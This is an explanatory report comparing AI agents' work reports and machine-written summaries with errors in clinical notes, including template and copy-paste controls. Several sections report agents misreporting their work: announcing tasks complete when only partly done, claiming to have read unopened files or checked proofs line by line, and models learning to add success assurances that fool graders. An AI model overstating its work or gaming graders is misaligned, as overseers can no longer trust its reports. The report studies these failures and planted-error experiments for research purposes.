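"All tests pass" can be true and still mislead, because a reader may think the work is finished when the tests covered only part of it. In the "Done" case above, 225 tests had passed, but the agent had sent the changes to the wrong place. In another case from Yang and colleagues, the agent had to make sure that a database's tables had the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) whether the tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests passed, and the agent announced "All tasks complete," but for some tables the program stopped before creating the indexes.

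An agent can also vouch for a check it did not properly carry out. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single mathematical proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model approved the proof and restated the step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also wrote that every step had a justification and that it had checked the argument line by line. The faulty step was the only one without a justification. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognized a familiar argument and described what such a proof normally contains. They do not report how often this happened.

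Companies that sell automated compliance services also produce many attestations. One of them, Delve, marketed AI-powered certification for standards such as SOC 2, under which an independent auditor reports on a company's security controls. In an anonymous online post, *Delve*, DeepDelver accused the company of producing identical audit reports for all its clients and falsely claiming independent verification. Corporate Compliance Insights describes the accusers as former customers who relied on a leaked spreadsheet.

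IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an analysis of the leaked material found nearly identical wording in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. In all 259 reports of one type, the auditor's conclusions matched word for word, including a sentence with a missing word. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. The accusations are not findings by a court or regulator.

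The shared mistake suggests that the reports had a common source, but it does not show that nobody examined the clients' security. The same words can be accurate for many companies, as with normal findings in medical notes. The accusers also make a more serious allegation, that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended. If so, the conclusions could not have rested on evidence from the whole period. Speed can also be a warning sign, as the very short visits were in the MD2U case. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* raises concerns about the volume of SOC reports that auditors sign, often within days or weeks.

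Identical mistakes across hundreds of documents suggest that the reports came from a template, since a language model writing each one from scratch would probably vary the wording. Even if the accusations are true, they do not show that an AI agent wrote the reports.

### How do these errors compare with those in medical notes?

Most of the agents' errors have a counterpart in medicine, but none of the matches is exact.

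| Agent's error | Closest medical error | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| A health check on old software reported for the new version | A copied line about treatment that started "today" | The copied line was once true, but the agent's statement about the new version never was |
| A real number attached to the wrong experiment | A wife's medical history in her husband's chart | The agent's files usually contain the number's real source, while the chart may not show where the history came from |
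| "All tasks complete" after part of the work | A full normal examination inserted by a template | The agent did some of the work, while a template can insert findings when nobody examined the patient |
| A claim to have read files that the agent never opened | A supervisor's signature on a note the supervisor did not read | The agent's log shows which files it opened, while a record that someone opened a note does not show that they read it |
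| An unproven cause stated as fact | A diagnosis without enough evidence | This is a mistake in reasoning more than in documentation |

Default statements also differ in how often they are right by chance. A template's "ears normal" is usually correct even when nobody examined the ears, but an unchecked claim that complex software is finished is not usually correct.

The largest gap in the comparison is omissions. They were the most common error in the intensive care notes that Grattan and colleagues studied, but none of the studies of agents counted actions that agents left out of their reports. Smyth and colleagues looked at whether agents disclosed work they had not done. Yang and colleagues' method checks only the claims in a report, so a report could count as perfectly faithful under it even if the agent had deleted a file and not mentioned it. The 37% figure also cannot be compared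 with the 86% of intensive care notes that contained an error, because the two studies counted different things.

Repetition is probably also harder to detect in agents' reports. Copied medical text matches the words of an earlier note, but an agent usually composes a new sentence for each report. It could describe the old version's health check as "deployed and healthy" on Monday and "live and running normally" on Tuesday, and a program that looks for duplicated text would find nothing. No study has measured how much text agents' reports repeat, so this is an inference from how the systems work. It suggests that the redundancy ratio, already a poor measure of accuracy in medicine, would be an even worse one for agents.

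### Why do agents overstate their work?

The leading explanation is that training rewards agents for appearing to finish. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing false claim of success can score as well as a true one, and an honest admission that part of the work is missing may score worse. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards favor working code and responses that signal completion, because honest reporting is harder to measure.

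Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to predict the output of software tools. The model began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. Some graders are harder to fool. In another test that Yang and colleagues cite, persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

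Smyth and colleagues also offer an explanation that would hold even if the grader was never fooled. If the training tasks were short enough that a model always finished them, finishing the work and reporting that it was finished would have earned the same reward every time, so training would not have favored one over the other. The difference would appear only later, on a task long enough that finishing it took a lot of effort.

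OpenAI tried to correct o3 by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, yet in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews they claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Nobody ran the same reviews on versions of the models without the training, so this result does not prove that the training had no effect. The file reviews were also possible to finish, and a model that had learned to admit failure on impossible tasks might not do the same on possible ones.

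Tang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Smyth and colleagues did not test whether rewards cause overclaiming. A developer could test this by training two groups of copies of one model on the same long tasks. The grader would see only the final reports from one group, but would check the other group's reports against the full event logs and mark down claims that the logs contradicted. If the copies graded on reports alone overclaimed much more often on new tasks, the reward would be a likely cause. If both groups overclaimed equally often, the overclaiming would more likely come from an earlier stage of training, or from models describing what finished work usually looks like instead of checking their own.

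## What happens when later models and agents rely on machine-written records?

Errors and gaps in machine-written records often carry over into the work of the next model that reads them. In one experiment, researchers planted an unsupported diagnosis in a hospital record, and the main model tested repeated it in 16% to 25% of its summaries. In another, agents that resumed a task from a model-written summary finished only 57% of tasks they had always completed before. These results mostly come from a single handover, and researchers know much less about what happens after many handovers.

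### AI summaries in hospital records

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how a language model copes with a record that another model has helped to write. They had models use the records of 300 hospital admissions to write the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts the stay. They first added notes of about 200 words each to the records, so that the added text made up between 5% and 50% of the final record. At 50%, a 4,000-word record gained another 4,000 words, or about 20 notes.

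In one version of each record, the extra notes were AI summaries of the notes up to that point. In the others, they were copied text or template filler of the same length in the same places. An AI judge compared each hospital course with the one the patient's clinician had written and scored its accuracy from 1 to 5. When half the record was inserted text, the AI summaries lowered the accuracy scores more than any of the other insertions did.

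| Text inserted instead of AI summaries | What it contained | Advantage in accuracy over AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Copied passages | Random paragraphs from earlier notes | 0.47 points |
| Template filler | General wording with no facts about the patient | 0.43 points |
| Copied problem lists | Recent assessments and plans | 0.37 points |

The effect was modest but consistent. Liu and colleagues put it at about half the variation between repeated runs of the same model, and accuracy was no lower when AI summaries made up only a tenth of the record. When they made up a quarter, all seven models wrote hospital courses that were less similar to the clinician's than when the insertions were copied problem lists. Liu and colleagues measured this similarity by counting shared word sequences, so the result did not depend on the AI judge, which was the same model that had written the inserted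 summaries.

To test whether the damage came from the wording of AI text or from its content, Liu and colleagues had the summarizing model reword the copied problem lists while keeping their content. The rewording made almost no difference. At the highest dose, similarity to the clinician's version was the same with the reworded lists as with the copied ones, but 0.92 percentage points lower with the AI summaries, so the content was responsible for the damage.

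With the AI summaries, the main model wrote longer hospital courses, with about five more claims in each. The clinician's version supported a smaller share of these claims but contradicted hardly any more of them. Most of the extra material was therefore detail that the clinician had left out, and much of it may have been true. The researchers had asked for summaries with plenty of supporting findings and results, and the reading model probably carried some of this detail into its own text, so shorter summaries might do less damage.

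### An unsupported diagnosis that spreads

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues planted a specific error. A model reworded one passage in a patient's notes, then added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record. The addition was hedged, presenting the diagnosis only as suspected or not ruled out. The control record contained the same reworded passage without the diagnosis. The researchers counted the error as passed on only if the diagnosis appeared in the summary of the altered record and not in that of the control.

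The main model passed on 24.6% of diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. This difference could be due to chance. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. The two models with the highest accuracy scores passed on the most, possibly because they missed less of the record.

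The models almost always kept the hedge and very rarely stated the diagnosis as confirmed. In one sense they followed their instructions, which were to use only the notes and preserve any uncertainty in them. A model limited to the notes cannot detect that no clinician ever suspected the disease.

The planted diagnosis did not detectably change the main model's standard quality scores for accuracy, coverage, overall usefulness or similarity to the clinician's text. A hospital that monitored only average quality would miss this error, as it would miss errors in scribes' notes.

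A physician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged only 14 of the planted diagnoses to be truly unsupported. Most of the other ten were reasonable in light of the record, so the main rates partly measure the spread of plausible suggestions. Seven of the 14 unsupported diagnoses had been passed on, and the physician thought that five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. (The reviewers' sample deliberately overrepresented diagnoses that had spread, so seven out of 14 is not a rate.)

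The records came from a database that predates AI-written notes, and all the AI text in them was synthetic. The researchers used models they could run on their own computers, not the strongest available. The planted diagnoses usually had the formal titles used in billing codes, which clinicians seldom write in full. The experiment also had no version in which a clinician had written the unsupported diagnosis, so it does not show that AI errors spread more easily than human ones.

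Liu and colleagues tested only one round of reading. In a real hospital, the altered note would stay in the chart, and each later summary would be another chance for the diagnosis to spread. If five summaries each had an independent 24.6% chance of including it, the probability that at least one did would be 76% (1 − 0.754⁵). The true figure is probably lower, because some planted diagnoses are easier to overlook and would tend to be missed every time.

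### Removing copied text before a model reads it

Hospitals could also shorten the record before a model reads it. TRACE, Cahoon and colleagues' program for removing templates and repeated copies, cut the total text in Stanford charts by 47.3%. The average patient's chart shrank by less, 38.9%, because the longest charts shrank most. In a set of Boston hospital records that had no provenance data, TRACE could search only for repeated text and removed 12%.

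Fact extraction stayed about as accurate as before. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.004 for liver transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for obstetric patients. Charts shrank by an average of about 220,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which saved $0.17 to $2.20 each time a model read a whole chart.

TRACE removed some useful text. Two physicians reviewed a sample of the passages that TRACE had classed as templated. They judged that the notes' authors had themselves written between 0.3% and 6.6% of the characters, and they could not tell who or what had produced another 7% to 16%. The researchers did not check the copied passages in the same way. They also warn that TRACE may delete real examination findings whose wording is common enough to look like a template.

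Using the shortened Stanford records also changed predictions. A program that predicts readmission caught more of the patients who returned within 30 days but raised more false alarms, while one that predicts heavy bleeding after childbirth caught fewer cases but raised fewer false alarms. A hospital would need to test each use separately, because the overall score can change only slightly even when the program misses different patients.

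In the pneumonia example, TRACE would keep "Started antibiotics today" in Monday's note, where it was true, and delete the outdated copies from the later notes if they were part of a longer copied passage. But it would also keep the first instance of a false statement, and it would probably keep AI summaries and planted diagnoses because their wording is new.

Cahoon and colleagues' results fit those of Liu and colleagues, who found that copied and templated text did little harm to the models' summaries. For a model, ordinary note bloat may mainly waste space. However, Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, trained programs to recommend ventilator settings and found that those given repeated and new text separately scored better than those given the raw notes. The scores were estimates from past records,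 and nobody used the recommendations to treat patients.

### A wrong count in a project's state file

Coding agents also keep records for later readers. An agent on a long project may maintain a state file listing what is finished and what remains, so that a new session can continue without repeating work. The agent that reported 14 pending tasks instead of 10, in the case from Yang and colleagues, had added four to-do items to an existing six. The wrong total also entered the project's state file, STATE.md.

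When the user noticed the jump and asked about it, the agent listed the directory, found ten items and corrected the file. The correction still had to go through a pull request (a proposed change to the shared project) before it reached the user's main copy.

This error was easy to spot and did little damage. If the user had missed it, a later session could have started from the wrong total, even though the directory would have shown the right one. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often false claims spread into later work, which they list as a question for future research. However, 37% of the work reports they sampled contained an unfaithful claim, so there could be many false statements for later sessions to repeat.

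### Agents that resume from a summary

Agents also depend on summaries within a single task. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task eventually exceeds that limit. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents handle this by having a model summarize the history so far, which is called compaction. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

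In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of how much worse agents perform when they rely on machine-written summaries. They chose 200 tasks, mostly web searches and software repairs, that an agent had solved in all three of its attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and had one of 12 models condense the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then resumed from the summary, with its files as they were when the run stopped, and could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed to finish.

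Agents completed 56.7% of the tasks on average. The best summaries, by Claude Opus 5, raised this to 68.5%, and the worst lowered it to 46.0%. Chen and colleagues also tested agents that received neither the history nor a summary.

| Point in the task | Software, with summary | Software, without summary | Web search, with summary | Web search, without summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 52.9% | 26.9% |
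| 50% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 42.6% | 15.4% |
| 75% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 34.6% | 7.4% |

The two kinds of task differ because of where the agent's progress is stored. Late in a software repair, most of the changes are already in the project's files, where the agent can inspect them. Summarizing early in a software task did not help. The findings of a web search exist only in the agent's history, so a detail missing from the summary is lost unless the agent finds it again.

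Chen and colleagues had a model list the facts, decisions and unfinished steps that an agent would need to continue each task, about 28 per task. The summaries preserved 69.1% of these items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. Omissions were also the most common error in the intensive care notes. In failed runs, agents whose summaries lacked an important fact were more likely to repeat work they had already done.

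Distortions were rarer but could mislead an agent about what it knew. The summary presented an unconfirmed idea as settled in 57% of the failed runs that ended before using up their actions, and in 46% of those that used them up. These percentages cover only failed runs, so they do not show how often agents succeeded despite the same fault. An AI model assigned the labels, and the researchers checked only some of them.

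The 56.7% figure doesn't mean that ordinary agents fail nearly half the time after a summary, because the test was strict. An agent that needed even one more action than the original run counted as a failure, and more than nine in ten failures happened because the agent ran out of actions. Condensing the history to a tenth is also severe.

An agent can fail to follow even an accurate summary of earlier work. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) reports that a model may repeat a step that the handoff message correctly lists as finished.

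Summaries may also make agents less likely to check the original files. *CliffCompaction* (2026) compares coding agents given a summary of their history with agents given exact fragments of it with visible gaps. Agents with the full history reread files about 11 times per task. Agents with summaries reread them 2.4 additional times, and agents with fragments 5.0 additional times. A smooth summary can hide that something is missing, much as "ears normal" in a template can hide that no one examined the ears. The summaries may also have contained more of what the agents needed.

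### False entries in an agent's memory

Some assistants keep a memory of notes from earlier conversations, which they search when a new question arrives. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (*MemDoctor*, 2026) planted 133 false values in such a memory, each in a record the assistant needed for a question it had previously answered correctly. The assistant then continued through the rest of the conversation, adding and merging records as usual. As a control, the researchers reordered the sentences in the same records without changing any facts.

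At the end, 80% of the false values were still in memory. The assistant answered 45% of the questions wrongly, compared with 2% in the control. In 97% of the wrong answers, it quoted the false record as evidence, so a user who asked for a source would have been given that record.

The false value raised the error rate by 68 percentage points when the correct fact was stored nowhere else, but by only 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer. Independent records therefore limited the damage, which copies of the same false entry could not have done.

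When Jiang and colleagues had the assistant check its own memory for faults without telling it that its answer was wrong, it found no problem in two-thirds of these cases. They tested only one error at a time, in conversations about text and images rather than coding projects. The 80% figure also can't be used as the removal rate missing from the earlier calculation of how long copied errors last, because the number of times the assistant rewrote each record is unknown.

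A false entry left in an assistant's memory can keep causing errors even after the conversation is corrected. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 144 constructed conversations with small models. An error could persist through the assistant's memory or through follow-up questions based on it. Repairing only the questions removed 27.5% of the remaining error, while repairing only the memory removed 70.2% and repairing both removed 98.3%.

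Agents can also store general lessons from past tasks, and a bad lesson may return after it is deleted. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how an agent could follow a mistaken rule and later derive it again from the log of its actions. They found associations between old and new lessons that fit this account, but these do not prove that the old lessons caused the new ones.

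They also compared agents that stored logs of their past actions with agents that stored only lessons. The agents with logs succeeded more often in seven of the nine combinations of three task sets and three models, although the gap was sometimes tiny. The best results usually came from agents that kept the logs, wrote fresh guidance for each task and discarded that guidance afterward. This comparison does not isolate the effect of errors, because a short lesson can also lack details that the full log contains.

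### How this differs from model collapse

Model collapse is a decline in quality that can occur when developers train models on text generated by earlier models. Each time the cycle repeats, the new model may reproduce the real range of language and facts less faithfully. The change is in the model itself, so it can affect answers on any subject.

The experiments on records and memory involve no training, so reading a false chart does not change the model, which can still answer correctly about the next patient. The error is in the record, where someone can correct it, although copies may remain elsewhere.

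Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model does better or worse when the records it reads contain its own writing. When Qwen3.8-27B read records containing its own summaries, the hospital courses it wrote lost about as much similarity to the clinicians' versions as the main model's did (1.04 percentage points for Qwen and 0.97 for the main model when half the record was inserted text). The test covered only one round of reading, so a decline over many rounds is still possible.

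The two problems could combine if a developer trained a model on hospital notes that AI had helped to write. A false statement repeated across many charts could then influence the new model even after staff had corrected every chart.

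## Which documentation controls held up in medicine?

Redesigned note templates have the best evidence of any control, but it shows only that they make notes shorter and reduce copying for at least a few months. A hospital in Taiwan stopped doctors from saving notes that closely matched earlier ones. Copying there stayed lower for two and a half years and fewer patients had to return to the hospital, but the block may not have caused either change. No study of these controls appears to have checked notes against orders and medication records, as Grattan and colleagues did in intensive care, and found fewer errors afterward.

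### Three tests for a control

This evidence is more convincing when researchers measured an outcome that matters, had a fair comparison, and found that the effect lasted.

Errors and harm to patients matter most in judging a documentation control. Note length and the share of copied text are easier to measure, but they are poor substitutes, because a note gets shorter both when its author deletes an outdated line and when the author forgets to mention an antibiotic.

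A fair test of a documentation control compares clinicians who used it with similar clinicians who worked without it during the same months. Many studies instead compare notes from before and after a change, but interns probably write better notes in spring than in autumn even if the hospital changes nothing.

The length of a study matters because a new tool gets the most attention at launch, when trainers are on the wards to help. An effect seen in the first three months may be gone after three years.

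### Blocking notes that match earlier ones

The strictest control was at Tri-Service General Hospital, a teaching hospital in Taipei. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records*, analyzed 167,736 discharges there from 2016 through 2018. In July 2016 the hospital began comparing new progress notes with earlier documents. If a note was more than 70% similar, the computer would not save it. The hospital also kept training its staff and checked a tenth of inpatient notes each month to see how much copying remained.

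| Period | Copied text | Readmitted within 14 days for the same disease | Discharge summaries finished within 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2016, before the block | 35.7% | 3.46% | 93.7% |
| July 2016–May 2017 | 26.6% | 2.68% | 90.6% |
| Summer 2017 | 22.8% | 0.86% | 91.8% |
| Autumn 2017–December 2018 | 21.8% | 0.81% | 92.6% |

The share of patients who died in the hospital remained at about 2.7%, and the average stay was still about 6.6 days. Discharge summaries were late more often for most of the first year, which suggests that doctors needed time to adjust.

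Copying was already falling before the block began. The rate fell by about 2.1% a month in the first half of 2016, while the hospital was educating staff ahead of the policy, and by 2.3% a month during the first 11 months of the block. If the earlier decline had continued, copying would have averaged about 21% in the last period (35.7% × 0.979²⁵, since the midpoints of the first and last periods are 25 months apart), and it averaged 21.8%. Six months is a short baseline for such a projection, and the decline might have stalled without enforcement, but the figures do not show that copying fell further with the block than it would have on the earlier trend.

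The link to readmissions is weaker still. Between the first half of 2016 and the summer of 2017, copying fell by 12.9 percentage points and readmissions by 2.6. About 70% of the fall in copying came in the first 11 months of the block, but about the same share of the fall in readmissions came after that, during a summer when copying was rising from month to month. Cheng and colleagues emphasize a correlation of 0.62 between copying and the next month's readmissions, but any two rates that decline over three years tend to correlate.

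The improvement also seems too large to be an effect of reduced copying. Readmissions fell by more than three-quarters, while copying fell by about two-fifths. In the primary care study described earlier, copying mistakes contributed to only 2.6% of diagnostic errors. Something else probably changed at the hospital in 2017, such as discharge planning or the way staff recorded readmissions. The hospital also introduced electronic medication notes for inpatients that year. Without a comparison hospital, nobody can separate these explanations.

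Grattan and colleagues write that banning copy-paste has reduced readmissions but has not proved a durable way to curb copying. They cite Cheng and colleagues and the study of 50 patients with hospital-acquired conditions, which measured copying but did not test a ban. Both claims are too strong. The Taiwanese data do not establish that the block reduced readmissions. Copying rose briefly after about a year, with temporary peaks in February 2018, when the hospital had fewer staff over the New Year holiday, and in May, when new interns and residents arrived. But it never returned to its earlier average during the study. The more serious doubt is whether the block caused the decline.

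A 70% limit also lets many errors through. An otherwise new note could contain the outdated line "Started antibiotics today." and still pass, because the line is only 26 characters long. Doctors could also get under the limit by padding a note, which would make it longer but no more accurate. If the software measured similarity by the copied share of the characters, a doctor with 750 copied characters in a 1,000-character note could pass by adding 72 characters of any new text (750 ÷ 1,072 is just under 70%). Cheng and colleagues did not check the notes for errors or report whether doctors found ways around the block.

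Disallowing only copy-forward leaves other sources of note bloat in place. NYU Langone Health, a large New York health system, did not allow copy-forward in its hospitals, but clinicians could still copy and paste. Its physician leaders still considered note bloat serious enough to spend six months designing new templates, partly because the record software was filling notes with data nobody had selected.

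### Redesigned templates

Most note templates insert data automatically to save typing, but the new templates at NYU Langone insert very little. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* (Feldman, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) describes them. Each section has links that open the relevant results in a panel beside the note, where the clinician reads them before writing down what matters. The links disappear when the clinician publishes the note.

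Kahn, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *A Prescription for Note Bloat*, tested a similar design with interns at four university hospitals in California and Iowa. The template gave interns the sentence "I have reviewed all the labs from today. Pertinent labs include…" to complete, instead of importing every laboratory result. It ended with a checklist that included urinary catheters and discharge plans. Faculty compared 200 notes from before the change with 199 from afterward. Notes became about 25% shorter, and interns signed them at 2:10 p.m. on average instead of 3:27 p.m. The share of notes that included only relevant results rose from 29% to 63%, and the share that mentioned a discharge plan rose from 47% to 78%.

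Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Time and Note Characteristic Effects of an Electronic Health Record Template*, measured copied text directly at the University of California, Davis. The share of copied text in residents' progress notes fell from 54.7% to 32.7% after a new template became available. Residents also spent 3.6 minutes less on each progress note, which would save someone with eight patients about half an hour a day. They saved no measurable time on admission notes.

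A fourth project had less success. Fish and Nguyen report in *Less Is More* that a new template and a teaching session for interns at a New York hospital in 2025 barely changed the notes. They concluded that redesigning the template was not enough.

| Project | Notes compared | Change in progress note length | Change in copied share | Accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues, four hospitals | Autumn 2013 and spring 2014 | About 25% fewer lines | No figure | Rose from 3.8 to 4.1 out of 5 |
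| Feldman and colleagues, three campuses | November 2020 and spring 2021 | 45% fewer characters | No figure | None |
| Kelley and colleagues, one hospital | May 2021 and May 2022 | 8% fewer characters | 54.7% to 32.7% | None |
| Fish and Nguyen, one hospital | July–September 2024 and July–September 2025 | 3% fewer characters | 49% to 45% | None |

Two of the four projects compared the same months in successive years, so their interns were at the same stage of training. These two found much smaller reductions in length than the others. The templates also differed, so the difference in timing cannot explain the whole gap, but it is a reason to distrust the larger figures.

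The reductions reported at New York University cover only notes written with the new templates. They averaged about 40% across note types and were 45% for progress notes. Clinicians used the templates for 67% of progress notes, so if the rest stayed at their old length, the average progress note became about 30% shorter. Clinicians who already preferred short notes may also have been the quickest to adopt the templates.

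None of the four projects measured its effect for long. The New York University team stopped after three months, and the Davis comparison came four months after the template's release, so the projects do not show whether clinicians would gradually return to their old habits.

### Was it the template or the training?

Every project introduced training along with the template. At New York University, all 350 internal medicine providers received an online lesson, project leaders gave presentations at more than 15 meetings, and physicians with expertise in the software visited the wards in the first week. Some of the improvement could have come from the training rather than the template.

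The study by Kahn and colleagues seems to offer a way to separate the effect of the training from that of the template. The hospitals offered interns a lecture, but the template was optional, so some interns who had the training wrote notes in the second period without using the template.

| Notes | Average length | Average time signed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lecture and template | 361 lines | 3:27 p.m. |
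| Afterward, without the template | 326 lines | 3:07 p.m. |
| Afterward, with the template | 239 lines | 1:45 p.m. |

The lecture and a few more months of experience appear to have shortened notes by 35 lines, and the template by another 87, but these figures may partly reflect differences between hospitals. Interns used the template for 92% of notes in San Francisco, 90% in Los Angeles and only 21% in San Diego. Iowa did not contribute to the line counts. These rates imply that roughly 40 of the 50 or so notes without the template came from San Diego. The comparison of notes with and without the template is therefore largely between San Diego and the other two hospitals, which may have had shorter notes for other reasons.

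Kahn and colleagues also compared the quality of notes within each hospital. Notes with the template scored higher at all four, which they take as evidence that it works. The results from Iowa suggest another explanation, that interns who already wrote good notes were the ones who chose the template. Interns there used it for 79% of notes, and those notes scored higher than the rest, yet the hospital's scores did not improve significantly on any of the nine measures of quality. The average should have risen if the template had made most of the notes better, but it would not have changed if better writers had simply chosen the template.

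Training is a less likely explanation at Davis, where it consisted mainly of information sheets and short videos sent by email. However, residents used the new template for only about half of their progress notes in May 2022. If the other half still contained 54.7% copied text, the notes with the template must have averaged about 11%. That would be a surprisingly large drop for an optional template, so part of the decline may reflect differences between the two years' residents.

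Multiplying the Davis averages gives about 5,000 copied characters per note before the change and 2,750 afterward, a drop of almost 2,300. But the whole note shrank by only 764 characters, so about 1,500 characters of other text must have replaced what residents used to copy. Residents spent less time writing, so it's unlikely that they typed all of it. Some of it probably came from the template, and templated text can also be false.

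### Are the new notes more accurate?

Of the four projects, only the one by Kahn and colleagues reported a rating of accuracy. The rise from 3.8 to 4.1 is encouraging but weak evidence. The graders were faculty members involved in the project, and they could see which notes used the template. Three of them graded each note, and their agreement on the total quality score was poor, at 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A grader's general impression that a note is "free of incorrect information" is also much less reliable than checking each statement against the orders.

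A randomized trial provides contrary evidence. *Effect of Outpatient Note Templates on Note Quality* (Epstein, Cofrancesco and colleagues, 2021) compared two templates using a simulated patient visit. Because the trial was randomized, the result did not depend on which doctors preferred the new design. Residents found the new template shorter, less cluttered and more attractive. Faculty reviewers rated its notes higher for organization but lower for accuracy and usefulness, and total quality was about the same. A tidier note can evidently be less accurate, although a single simulated visit is little evidence about other templates.

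Another randomized study, *Exploring the Impact of Standardized, Condition-Specific Note Templates*, gave neurology residents templates for particular disorders. Their notes met more of the specialty's quality standards and took no longer to write. The study measured whether the notes met those standards, not whether each statement in them was true.

In *The Impact of Structured and Standardized Documentation on Documentation Quality*, a retrospective study of outpatient notes, quality scores were 20% higher after clinics adopted structured forms, even though the notes became longer. Its explanation is that clinicians are less likely to forget an item when the form displays it. Omissions were the most common error in the intensive care notes, so a template that prompts for missing treatments might prevent more errors than one that only shortens the note.

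These results may also explain an apparent conflict with the intensive care study, where residents wrote longer notes with more templated text on busy days. Grattan and colleagues point out that Kahn and colleagues designed their template to limit automatic text and taught interns how to use it. An ordinary template that imports everything increases the amount of automatic text.

### Marking and monitoring copied text

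A hospital can allow copying but make it visible. The record software could show copied passages in another color, or display the original author and date when a reader hovers over them. A physician who saw "PE" in a chart could then learn that it came from a note written nearly a decade earlier, and that the later notes had only repeated it.

Several organizations told the working group described by Tsou and colleagues that their record systems slowed down significantly after they introduced such a display. A note with text from many sources can also become a patchwork of colors that is hard to read, and users may turn the feature off. Epic's system could trace every character by 2018, but Dean knew of very few organizations that used this systematically to teach clinicians.

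No one appears to have tested whether readers catch more errors when they can see which text is copied. This would not be hard to test. Researchers could take a simulated chart with planted problems, like the one March and colleagues gave to interns, and mark the copied passages for half of the participants.

Hospitals can also monitor how much each clinician copies, but early attempts produced little of use. For The Record, a trade magazine, describes a health system whose technical staff wrote a program to search for repeated phrases. The program often flagged text by mistake, so someone had to check its reports by hand, and many of them ran to hundreds of pages.

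*A Practical Approach for Monitoring the Use of Copy-Paste in Clinical Notes* (Vawdrey, Cauthorn and colleagues, 2022) describes a more workable system at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system where more than 4,100 clinicians write notes. In 2020, its clinicians wrote about 2.3 million inpatient notes and 6.6 million clinic notes.

| Geisinger notes, 2020 | Notes with any copied text | Copied share of all text |
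|---|---|---|
| Inpatient | 42% | 19% |
| Outpatient clinic | 18% | 12% |

If notes with and without copying were equally long, copied text would make up, on average, about 45% of an inpatient note that contained any (19 ÷ 42). An average across all notes therefore understates how much some notes rely on earlier text. Geisinger adds each clinician's figures to the regular performance reviews that hospitals need for accreditation. Clinicians who copy too much can receive training, as can those who never copy but might save time by doing so. Vawdrey and colleagues present this as a monitoring method, and their abstract does not report any change in copying or errors.

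Individual feedback makes the most sense when a few people do most of the copying. In the Veterans Affairs records that Thielke and colleagues searched, 4.2% of authors were responsible for more than 80% of copied examinations, according to Tsou and colleagues. Copying may be less concentrated now, since every resident's note in the intensive care sample contained copied text.

Grattan and colleagues also recommend giving clinicians figures on their own copying, but in their sample the copied share of a note poorly predicted its errors. A clinician could therefore copy less without making fewer mistakes. Feedback on errors would be more useful, but someone has to find them first, which in the intensive care study meant checking notes by hand.

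Some practices rely on a person instead of software to control copying. An auditor at a large group practice told MDedge, a medical news site, that the practice had very few problems because she worked closely with the doctors. She was describing the value of her own job, and the article gives no error counts to support her claim.

Access logs are the most widespread form of monitoring. To protect confidentiality, the security rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires health care organizations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. A log can show that a supervisor opened a resident's note or that an employee looked at a neighbor's chart, but the rule doesn't require anyone to check whether the note is accurate.

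### Patients as readers

Patients know things about a visit that a hospital's auditors can't find in the record, such as whether the doctor examined them. The largest survey of what they notice, by Bell and colleagues, went to patients of health systems in Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Washington State in 2017.

| Group | Number | Share of the group above |
|---|---|---|
| Patients invited | 136,815 | |
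| Replied | 29,656 | 21.7% |
| Had read a note and answered the questions about mistakes | 22,889 | 77.2% |
| Had found what they thought was a mistake | 4,830 | 21.1% |
| Thought the mistake was serious | 2,043 | 42.3% |

About 9% of all the note readers found a mistake they considered at least somewhat serious, including 480 patients who called it very serious. People who have found a mistake may be more willing to answer a survey about their notes, which would make these shares too high. But even if nobody else found one, the 4,830 patients who did would be 3.5% of everyone invited. A smaller survey, *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, got a similar result, with 79 of 445 patients (17.8%) reporting errors in their records.

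The very serious mistakes that Bell and colleagues could classify most often concerned a diagnosis (27.5%) or the patient's medical history (23.9%). In 23 cases, patients found a note or information that belonged to someone else, and in 12 the record named the wrong side of the body. One patient noticed that a summary of a laboratory report listed two cancerous lymph nodes while the full report listed three. The physician had read only the summary, and the extra node changed the treatment options.

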